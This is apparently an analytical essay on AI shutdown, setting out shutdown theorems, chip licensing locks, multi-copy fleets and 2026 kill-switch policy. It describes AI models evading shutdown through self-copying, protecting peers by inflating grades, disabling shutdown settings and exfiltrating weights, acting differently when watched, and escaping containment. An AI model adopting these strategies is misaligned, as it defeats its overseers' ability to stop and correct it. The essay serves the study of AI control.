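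A capable agent might also find a flaw in the lock, and nobody can rule this out for a design that exists only on paper. That is a good reason not to rely on the lock alone, but the lock could still help. Suppose one agent in ten would resist being stopped, and the lock defeats nine out of ten attempts to get round it. If the two failures are independent, only one agent in a hundred resists successfully. They probably aren't independent, since an agent that can fool its trainers may also be good at beating locks. But even if half of the resisting agents could beat the lock, one agent in twenty would resist successfully, rather than one in ten.

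Each safeguard also allows the other to be weaker. Thornley worried that a trained dislike of interfering with shutdown might be too weak. In the 100-point example, where the agent could cut the chance of a lapse from 30 to 10 per cent, the dislike would have to be worth more than 20 points to stop the agent from doing so. If a better lock let the agent cut the chance only to 29 per cent, a dislike worth slightly more than 1 point would be enough.

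## Who gives the stop order and how well they judge

In the off-switch game, one human controls the switch and knows how good the robot's plan is. A real switch would belong to a government department, a company or a group of organisations. These bodies have their own interests and learn about the AI from other people's reports, which often arrive late. They can stop an AI that is doing no harm or fail to stop one that is doing harm.

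### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already stopped two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter that arrived on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. They were unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

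The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that outsiders could not check the government's reasoning because it had not published the order. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the stop hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

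Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the order. The Pentagon had already tried to blacklist Anthropic, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* This doesn't prove that the June order was political, but a political order would resemble the lightning strike in the off-switch game, since it would come whether or not the models were dangerous.

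### Who could hold the keys

On a licensed chip, whoever can sign a licence decides whether the chip runs. Under a 2024 proposal that Slashdot summarised, a regulator would periodically renew the licence and the chip's maker would administer it. A regulator loses no sales when an AI stops, but it sees the AI only from outside and answers to politicians, so it could easily stop an AI that should keep running or fail to stop one that shouldn't.

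A company that holds its own keys knows more and can act faster. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is genuine, and that it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. But in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND says companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using such a switch, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and set them back against competitors. A company would therefore probably order few wrongful stops but miss too many necessary ones.

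Several parties could also share control. Each could have its own key, or a threshold scheme could split one key into shares so that any two of three holders could sign together without anyone assembling the whole key. With the threshold scheme, the chip would still check just one ordinary signature.

Sharing control has opposite effects on a button and on a licence. If three parties must agree to press a button, each of them can block a stop. If three parties must sign a licence, each of them can cause one. Suppose each holder refuses a licence for dangerous work 90 per cent of the time and for harmless work 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen and a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed. If all these events are independent, the results are:

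| Signatures needed to renew | Dangerous work continues | Harmless work stops | A thief can sign licences | Lost keys halt every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 3.0% | 0.0001% |

In every column, requiring any two of three signatures is better than having a single holder. The advantage depends on the holders judging independently. If all three rely on the same company report, they will tend to be wrong together, and the extra signatures will add little.

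Wrongful stops also affect whether a well-meaning agent accepts the lock. In the +10/−20 example, the robot has a reason to accept it only if the authoriser is more than twice as likely to stop a bad plan as a good one, and all four arrangements meet that condition. A robot that thinks the bad version has a probability of 0.01 needs a ratio of about 50 to 1. Any two of three achieve about 134 to 1, but a single holder achieves only 18 to 1 and three compulsory signatures only 7 to 1.

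A thief with a stolen signing key could keep chips running but could not stop other people's, because a chip halts only when licences stop arriving. An attacker who wanted to stop chips would destroy the keys or block the renewal service, perhaps for a ransom. According to Slashdot, the 2024 proposal warned that criminals might target a badly implemented switch. Backup keys protect against destruction but give thieves more keys to steal.

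A government can abuse the system for political ends by refusing to sign licenses. If three governments must all sign, any one of them can shut down a rival's chips. If two of the three signatures are enough, a government needs an ally to do that, but two allies could also license a dangerous project of their own over the third's objections.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall that each chip might need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. Nobody could judge 1,440 messages a day individually, so computers would have to send them unless a person intervened. With licences this short, the authoriser could stop a chip within a minute, but a brief outage would stop it too.

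### Matching the order to the incident

An authoriser that correctly judges an AI to be dangerous still has to work out what to switch off. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain that people can intervene at many levels, from the power supply and the chips to the network and the software. Each level has an owner with technical control of the switch, who may not be the AI's developer. Each level also has narrow and broad options, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre.

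The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the account or network address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures and more coordination. Whoever gives the order therefore has to establish:

- where the incident is coming from;
- which action, or combination of actions, would stop it with the least disruption;
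- who controls the means of doing that, and how to contact them;
- how to verify that it worked.

The off-switch game reduces these four judgements to one. An authoriser with a 90 per cent chance of getting each judgement right would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time.

Something on this list went wrong in both of the summer's main incidents. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. In June the Commerce Department knew whom to contact, but its order about foreign users also took the models away from Americans.

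Some companies already sell switches that are much narrower than an operating licence. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, by blocking the credentials that agents need.

### What governments have proposed

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to maintain the ability to stop the system running, cut off users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that one of the following had occurred:

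- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

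Only the second of these requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the department could sometimes act before harm occurs. But events during structured testing don't count. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an event identical to the Hugging Face break-in would therefore apparently not trigger the new power, although the bill's sponsors cited the break-in as a reason for creating that power.

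The company would keep control of the off-switch, and the government would rely on fines to enforce stop orders. These could reach $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company whose model earned more than that would still make money while defying an order, though the Attorney General could also take it to court.

The bill has some protection against wrongful stops. An order has to be proportionate, and the company must preserve the model's weights, so it could start the model again later. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary didn't reply, that would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

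Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends.

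California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September directing state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived a kill-switch idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The order does not itself create a switch. Five days after issuing it, Newsom appointed four experts to advise on the work, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists a compulsory emergency shut-off among the "proposals under consideration". Another proposal is to place independent reviewers inside AI companies, which would help the authoriser, who lacks first-hand information.

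The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that the threatening systems would be American. That is a fair objection to a switch that works only in Britain, but not to an American or international one.

None of these three governments' plans requires a mechanism in chips. A company could comply with the American bill using software alone, and California is considering a shut-off that companies would develop for their models.

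### The case against, and the reply

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The American bill names the official and lists the actions, but it sets very broad conditions for using them. A model in ordinary use that put off a shutdown to finish its work, as Kimi did in one ShutdownMod test, might count as interfering with a shutdown instruction. The Secretary could then order action against the model, and would only have to keep that action proportionate.

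Other critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993, with two agencies each holding part of a spare key to every chip. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could get round the arrangement without obtaining the agencies' keys. Chip locks could have a similar weakness, since dividing the signing keys does not protect against a flaw in the chip. The comparison is weaker for the bill, because companies such as OpenAI already have the kind of control the bill would require.

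All software has flaws that need patching, and after the June shutdown, the R Street Institute asked in *The Fable Fiasco* whether the government can now switch off an AI company whenever somebody finds one. The Center for Data Innovation proposes written notice, a chance to respond, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. It argues that in June, officials should have told Anthropic about the jailbreak in confidence and given it time to fix the problem. This process would be sensible for most flaws but too slow for an agent already attacking other people's computers.

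Supporters of a government switch reply that leaving the decision to companies is also too slow. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* points out that a developer who noticed a serious problem in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator might also have to stop several companies at once, and ControlAI says no infrastructure exists for this. These points answer the case for relying on companies alone, but they don't address the worry about abuse.

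Both sides of the argument over abuse can cite the June shutdown. It shows that officials can already stop a model without a kill-switch law, using powers whose legal basis the Harvard Law Review's blog has questioned. Rejecting every bill would leave them free to try this again. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process for such decisions. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

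A chip licence would need stronger protection against bad orders than the bill provides. An order under the bill takes effect only if the company carries it out, so the company can challenge a bad order in court first, though it risks a fine. A government that held the only signing key could stop the company's chips by not renewing their licences, before any court had considered the government's reasons.

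## What fails when the same model runs in many data centres

Thornley's theorems and the off-switch game each describe one agent with one switch. Thorstad replaces the switch with a more general request to stop, but the request still goes to a single agent. In practice, a popular model runs as thousands of instances in many data centres, and anyone who holds its weights can start more. The illustrative calculations below extend the single-agent models to several copies.

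### One switch stops the agent

Thornley's First Theorem assumes that pressing the button ends the agent's run at once, and the off-switch game assumes that the human's "off" always works. Suppose instead that a model runs at 100 sites and an order to stop works at each site with probability 0.99. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For that chance to reach 0.99, the order would have to work at each site with probability 0.9999.

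Real sites are unlikely to fail independently. They may run the same shutdown software, with the same bug in it, or wait for an order from the same office. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. The table keeps each site's chance of failure at about 1 per cent and changes only the cause:

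| Cause of failure | All 100 sites stop | No site stops | Average number still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults at each site | 37% | Almost never | 1 |
| One flaw shared by all sites | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| Half shared, half separate | 60% | 0.5% | 1 |

Which row is worst depends on what a surviving instance can do. If one survivor can restart the others from stored weights, separate faults are worse, because they leave at least one survivor 63 per cent of the time. If the harm depends on how many instances are running, the average harm is the same in every row, but a shared flaw concentrates it in the rare case where nothing stops. Sending the order again does not help with a shared bug, but with separate faults it raises the chance of stopping every instance from 37 to 99 per cent, provided the second attempt is independent of the first.

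If every site depends on one office and that office loses its connection, a system of buttons leaves every instance running, while a system of licences stops them all, including the harmless ones.

The same multiplication applies to instances that can choose whether to obey. In ShutdownMod, Fable 5 failed to comply with 0.1 per cent of orders on one set of tasks, which is close to perfect for a single agent. If 1,000 instances each failed independently at that rate, all of them would comply only 37 per cent of the time. Instances with the same weights and similar tasks would probably make similar choices, so all of them might comply much more often than that, with a small chance that many refuse together.

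The First Theorem still predicts what each instance will do about a switch it can influence, but not how likely the model as a whole is to stop.

### Being off is final

Russell argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But a second robot could still fetch it. Both his argument and Thornley's Third Theorem, which concerns how much an agent will sacrifice to control its shutdown button, rely on the assumption that shutdown ends everything the agent was going to achieve.

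Suppose *n* copies of a model are working towards a goal worth V, and any one of them can achieve it. People stop each copy independently with probability *p*. The goal fails only if they stop every copy, which has probability pⁿ. A copy that blocks its own stop makes success certain, so it gains V·pⁿ. With *p* = 0.1:

| Number of copies | Gain from blocking when each copy gets a separate order | Gain from blocking when one order stops all |
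|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1V | 0.1V |
| 2 | 0.01V | 0.1V |
| 3 | 0.001V | 0.1V |

If V is 100 points and blocking a stop order takes 5 points' worth of work, a lone copy blocks the order because doing so gains it 10 points. When three copies face separate orders, a copy gains only 0.1 points by blocking its own, so it accepts. If one order would stop all three, a copy again gains 10 points by blocking it, so it resists.

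Tests on a single instance can understate how strongly a model would resist an order to stop every copy. An instance that expects another copy to take over has little reason to resist, so it would look shutdownable in a test like ShutdownMod, where each order concerned one agent and one task. Researchers could check for this by testing two versions of the same order, one that stops only that instance and one that stops every copy.

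How much other copies reduce an agent's loss from being shut down depends on its goal. If the goal is for a bug to be fixed, any copy can achieve it, but an agent whose goal is to fix the bug itself loses just as much however many copies there are. Copies with separate tasks also can't always replace one another, particularly if stopping one discards hours of unsaved work.

An agent can also make itself harder to stop without touching a switch, by adding copies of itself. If each copy is stopped by a separate order, going from one copy to two is worth 0.1V − 0.01V = 0.09V to the agent. If one order stops every copy it reaches, another copy within reach is worth nothing, but a copy out of reach is worth the full 0.1V. A switch that covers the whole fleet therefore removes this reason to add copies within the fleet, but gives the agent more reason to place one outside it.

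Even after every instance has stopped, someone may restart the model. Conitzer considers sealing an AI off from the world and looking at its work only after shutting it down. The AI could design the work to trick people into reactivating it outside the sandbox. It might do so in case someone looked at the work before the shutdown, and it would have a further reason if it expected a restarted copy to pursue the same goal.

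The Third Theorem still holds if "shutdown" means ending every copy that could do the agent's work. But then the size of the sacrifice it predicts depends on whether the agent thinks a shutdown order covers one copy or all of them, and a designer has to plan for the larger sacrifice.

### The order is about this agent

In the off-switch game, the robot can infer from an "off" order that its own plan is bad, but when the order goes to a whole fleet, each instance can infer only that something is wrong somewhere.

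In a simple example, ten instances of a model are running. Nine are doing work worth +1 each, and one is doing something worth −20. Letting them all run is worth 9 − 20 = −11, and stopping them all is worth 0. Stopping only the harmful one would be worth 9, but if people can't tell which it is, they should stop all ten.

An instance that knows no more than the people ordering the shutdown will agree to stop. It has a one in ten chance of being the harmful instance, so the expected value of carrying on is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, compared with 0 for stopping. Conflict arises when an instance knows, or thinks it knows, that its own task is harmless. If it counts only that task, carrying on is worth 1, so it ignores the order. Garber and colleagues found the same pattern with a single AI that had private information and bypassed a rational person.

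Making each instance pursue the good of the whole fleet does not fix this. If the other nine stop, an instance that is confident it is harmless still expects to add 1 by carrying on. But the harmful instance runs on the same weights and may be just as confident. If all ten follow the rule "carry on if you are confident", the result can be −11, compared with 0 if all ten obey. An instance accepts the order only if it treats its choice as a rule for every copy, or if it values obedience for its own sake, as an agent with Nayebi's ranked scores does.

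Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, which concerns existential catastrophe, requires agents to shut down on request when their own actions would lead to one. Nine harmless instances could meet that requirement while ignoring an order meant for all ten. Theorem 1 of the off-switch game still holds if the ten count as a single robot with a joint plan worth −11, but somebody then has to build agents that treat themselves as one robot.

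### How long a run lasts when there are copies

A POST agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, which Thornley defines as runs in which shutdown occurs "after different lengths of time". When the agent has copies, the length of a run could be defined in three ways, and each gives the agent different incentives.

Suppose the length is the time until this instance stops. A paperclip agent can give up one paperclip to start a copy that will make five more after the original has stopped. Copying gains four paperclips overall however long the original runs, so a neutral agent makes the copy. It allows its own shutdown, but the copy continues its work. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists copying among the ways future agents might resist shutdown, and under this definition of length, POST would do nothing to discourage it. The agent would lack this motive only if its goal ignored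 everything that happened after its own shutdown.

Alternatively, the length of a run could be the time until the last copy stops. Suppose two copies are running and the second is certain to last ten steps. Stopping the first after one step loses nine steps of its work but leaves the length of the run unchanged. Since a POST agent has preferences between runs of the same length, the first copy will give something up to avoid being stopped. People could no longer count on being able to shut down one copy while leaving another running.

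Under a stricter reading, the agent can prefer one run to another only if each copy's stopping time is the same in both. This removes both incentives but makes training much harder. With two possible lengths for each of ten copies, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and the DReST reward, which teaches an agent to mix two lengths evenly, would have to cover them all. The agent also would not give anything up to start a new copy, even if its user needed the help, because runs with and without that copy would not match.

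Copying doesn't affect Thornley's proof that such an agent ignores how likely each possible length of time before shutdown is. But what the proof guarantees depends on whose shutdown is meant. The strict reading best fits a fleet of copies, but nobody has yet trained an agent that way.

### No unstoppable subagents

Soares and colleagues require subagents to obey shutdown commands too, which Thornley's three conditions do not.

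Carey and Everitt define shutdown as complete only when the AI and all its subagents have stopped. They separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so an agent can obey and still not be shut down because something it created earlier is running. They point out that pulling the plug is ineffective if the system has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, an agent that shuts down would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

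This definition lets causal indifference discourage unstoppable subagents, because the agent loses points if anything is still running after a shutdown order. The score must therefore cover every subagent. If it depended only on whether the original agent had stopped, causal indifference would offer no protection.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how hard it is to write such a score by simulating an agent that runs a car factory. A petrol car scores 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that, while an electric car always scores 1. Without a correction, the agent diverts some production into lobbying to have the button pressed later. A compensating term, similar to the one in utility indifference, stops the lobbying.

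Holtman then lets the agent build a second petrol line run by a subagent. A line that stops on command costs the same as one that doesn't, so the agent is indifferent between them. To break the tie, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation where an agent pursuing the post-press goal could no longer reach a minimum score. An unstoppable line would keep making cars at −2 points each, so the agent now builds the line that stops.

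But the penalty misses a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the goal that applies after the stop button is pressed counts finished cars, not engines. Holtman considers penalising every unstoppable subagent, which would require definitions of "subagent" and "stopped" without loopholes. Even simple cases are unclear. If the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for its cars, it can end the subsidy but may have no right to disband the club. Another suggestion is to make components with a built-in stop function cheaper than those without one.

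Holtman assumes that agents will want stoppable subagents anyway, since an agent unsure of its future needs benefits from being able to stop and redirect its helpers. The claim that the design meets all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions depends on this assumption to satisfy the one about subagents. It is a reasonable guess about ordinary work, but an agent's interest in having subagents obey it does not ensure that they will obey people once the agent is off.

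An operating licence doesn't need to define a subagent, because Petrie's security blocks halt whatever the chip is running, whether a person, an agent or an agent's subagent started it. Shutdown theory has struggled to get the same result from an agent's goals. The exception is a subagent on someone else's chip. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server and starts a copy there, the copy runs for as long as the authoriser keeps renewing the stranger's licences.

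Holtman also describes a dead man's switch inside the agent. An operations centre regularly sends signed messages permitting the agent to keep its normal goal. If the messages stop, the agent behaves as if its stop button had been pressed. One centre could stop many copies by no longer sending them. Unlike a licence, the messages control only software that checks for them, so a subagent built without the check would keep running.

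### Agents that help other agents

The theorems also assume that an agent cares only about its own switch. Conitzer gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. Under some decision theories, an agent should take into account that similar agents will probably choose as it does. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about theirs, and functional decision theory treats it as the output of a procedure they share. In Conitzer's example, an AI that wants to be off might help similar AIs shut down just before it shuts down itself, because if it helps them, they are more likely to help it. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, the AI would not have this reason to help.

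The same reasoning could lead agents that want to stay on to protect each other. Suppose each of two copies can give up 5 points to raise the other's expected score by 20. A causal reasoner, which counts only the effects of its choice on its own score, expects to lose 5 by helping. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about its twin's, and is certain they will choose the same way, expects to gain 20 − 5 = 15. Without that certainty, it still expects to gain if its decision to help raises the probability that its twin helps by more than 25 percentage points, and two instances of one model are about as similar as agents can be. If the copies also share a goal that either can achieve, a causal reasoner has a reason to help as well.

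Conitzer proposes a partial fix, which is to give the AI the goal "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs". Conitzer does not expect today's AI to reason like this, but current models do sometimes protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight models in a fictional company. Each had to grade another model's work or manage the files that held the other model's weights, and doing the job faithfully would lead to that model's shutdown. The instructions did not include protecting the other model, and the tested model learned only how well the two had worked together.

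All eight models protected the other at least some of the time, in four ways:

- They raised its grade above the threshold for shutdown.
- They changed a setting to disable the shutdown mechanism.
- They followed instructions when they believed people were watching, and not otherwise.
- They copied its weights to another server.

Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the other model had been a good partner. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro was told to move only recently updated files, so it changed the date on the other model's weights to make them qualify. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. Open refusals also hinder a shutdown, but an operator can at least see them.

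The presence of another model also changed how some models treated their own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment with four models:

| Model | Experiment | Self-preservation alone | With another model present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Potter and colleagues | 1% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Yang | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2% | 83% |

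These increases are a second reason to distrust tests on a single instance. A model that seems to accept shutdown when it is alone may resist when it believes another model depends on it. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner".

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), supports the main finding but not every number. Across five models, protection mostly increased with the quality of the past relationship, as in the original. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues reran that model with their original set-up and also got different results, so its developer may have changed it since.

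The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Models protected the employee about as much as the AI. This makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation. The decision-theoretic explanation is also unlikely, since a human employee is hardly a copy whose choices mirror the model's own. The result fits better with another explanation Potter and colleagues consider, that safety training has taught models too broad an idea of harm. Confusion about the instructions explains little, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99 per cent of the misaligned runs the replication analysed, that model's written reasoning noted the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead.

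Whatever the cause, making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown button does not address its efforts to protect other agents. The First Theorem extends to this case. An agent that prefers another's button to stay unpressed, and can influence it without giving anything up, will try to prevent the press. This matters most where one AI supervises another. If an authoriser relies on a monitoring model to report when an agent should lose its licence, the monitor may inflate its report to protect the agent. The July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that such cooperation can arise outside experiments. According to the replication, the agents built a message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another.

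### Every copy is on a known, licensed chip

If a lock on the chip fixes the chance of shutdown whatever the agent does, the agent's preference about shutdown makes no difference. This argument fails if the model's weights can be copied to a chip that can run them and has no lock, and at present no accelerator in use has a lock.

*The Closing Window* points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours. The share of computing power that has locks can therefore be a misleading measure. If the world had 5 million accelerators, 99 per cent of them had locks, and each copy of a model needed eight, the 50,000 without locks could still run 6,250 copies.

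Some of those chips would be hard to find. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, states may stockpile hardware if they expect restrictions, and some chips sit in military data centres that governments won't open to inspectors. Relatively few large data centres hold the great majority of computing power, which makes control easier. But the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and *The Closing Window* doubts that anyone could reverse their spread once it had gone far enough.

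A model is much harder to shut down once its weights are released, because thousands of people may download them. Even a developer that keeps its weights private can't easily prove that it has deleted them. Training normally leaves many copies on different machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and nobody has worked out how to verify that all of them are gone. Some future models might also copy their own weights from server to server, and governments could then consider extreme measures against the infrastructure those models run on.

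Designs that act on the agent's goals have an advantage when a model runs in many data centres, because an exact copy has the same training as the original. A model that reliably accepts shutdown will do so on a smuggled chip as well as on a licensed one. But somebody has to find the copy to order it to shut down, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer obeys.

Copies can also share one job across many sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that are often confused. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers contribute chips and no central body is in charge. Newer methods can cut communication between sites by a factor of up to 500, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough.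 By 2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. Large companies and smaller groups have continued to publish better methods since.

A distributed system has an operator who can be ordered to switch it off, but a fully decentralised one would not. New machines could join without permission, and when one failed, the others would reorganise and carry on. Kryś and colleagues report that developers in this field recognise the "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. When they wrote, no training network was fully decentralised, and the models that existing networks had produced performed worse than others of their size.

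They also argue that open weights do not by themselves give everyone access to powerful AI, because running a model on a large scale still takes specialised chips that most people can't afford. This supports putting locks on the chips in large data centres, even if some copies of the model escape. A few copies on unlicensed hardware can do much less work than a fleet, but that doesn't help if one copy is enough to cause the harm.

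A dead man's switch in each chip would work better against a decentralised network than any central button, because it does not depend on finding who is in charge. Each chip would stop when its own licence ran out, however the network reorganised itself. But these networks are meant to use volunteers' consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre accelerators. To stop them with licences, governments would have to put locks into hardware that people buy to play games.

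## How stopping a chip differs from cutting its power

Cutting the electricity needs no lock, because every chip already depends on power, whether it is in a data centre or a gaming computer. In other ways, a power cut is much like a lapsed operating licence. Both work without the agent's consent, take away something every instance needs, and stop any subagents on the same chip.

The two differ in most other respects, and so do the gentler ways of stopping an AI:

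| | Request to the agent | Software halt | Licence lapse | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay after the decision | Until the agent reads it | Up to 35 seconds in Control Room | Until the allowance runs out, perhaps days | None at the chip, if backup power goes too |
| Reach | Agents that receive it and comply | Computers the operator controls | Chips with locks, wherever they are | Sites that people can find |
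| If the message does not get through | The agent carries on | In Control Room, output stops | The chip stops | The site carries on |
| What survives | Weights, saved work and whatever the agent tidies up | Weights and saved work | Weights, saved work and the rest of the server | Weights and saved work |
| Harm to others | Little | Little, if it hits the right job | Every job on the chip stops | Everything on the site stops, and the grid may suffer |
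| Who can restart it | Whoever instructs the agent | The operator | The authoriser | Whoever restores the electricity |
| Proof that it worked | The agent's word, or a check on its job | The operator's records | No new licences, if the lock is sound | Inspectors can check for power |

### Deciding and stopping

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains why OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to halt a job. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. To save time, this software keeps a temporary store of permissions, which may not immediately reflect a stop order. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

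Stopping a chip by letting its licence run out takes much longer. If an authoriser issues three-day licences and decides at a random moment to stop an AI, a busy chip will run for another 36 hours on average. An instance that writes 100 tokens a second would write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds and about 13 million in 36 hours.

People may also take longer to decide than a machine takes to stop. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to check an alert, about 50 times as long as Control Room needs. But according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts the flagged process if staff cannot confirm a false alarm in that time.

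On 20 September 2026 an automatic shutdown failed to stop an internal OpenAI research model that had found a gap in the filter keeping it offline and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. After the shutdown failed, the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A three-day licence would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of expiring sooner. Licences of that length are too long to rely on in an emergency, though they would eventually stop a run that nobody could stop by hand.

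### Which way each method fails

A licensed chip stops if it loses contact with its authoriser, while a machine keeps running if a power cut misses it. Suppose a fault blocks messages to one site in a hundred. Officials cutting the power to dangerous sites would leave one in a hundred running, and officials issuing licences to harmless sites would shut down one in a hundred by mistake. Such shutdowns cost money, and licences that lapse at random also give a well-meaning agent a reason to get round the lock, as the off-switch game showed.

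When the automatic shutdown failed in September, the run kept going. OpenAI announced a system called Control Room in November that stops the jobs if it fails, even if tampering caused the failure. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The models OpenAI offers to the public run on a separate, more centralised system with its own emergency procedures.

When a licensing system fails, the chip stops only if the fault is in the communication. A flaw in the lock or a stolen signing key leaves the chip running.

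### Backup power

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails, and these work just as well when somebody cuts the grid connection on purpose. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres going after they lost the grid. They put a grid cut last on a ladder of six responses to an AI that has escaped control:

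1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects the problem. This fails if the AI hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or the cloud provider disconnects the agent from the network or cancels its credentials. This fails if the agent holds accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on machines the developer does not control.
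4. The data centre's operator shuts down the site. This fails if the operator is unwilling or out of reach, or if the AI has compromised the operator.
5. Authorities make network companies cut off the site. This fails if they miss a single connection.
6. A utility or grid operator cuts the electricity. This fails if backup power takes over, or if the agent can use computers abroad.

A data centre's operator can turn off both the mains supply and the backup generators, but an electricity company can cut only the mains. A grid cut therefore works only if somebody also stops the generators or keeps fuel from reaching them. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" and find that American officials could not lawfully order one quickly.

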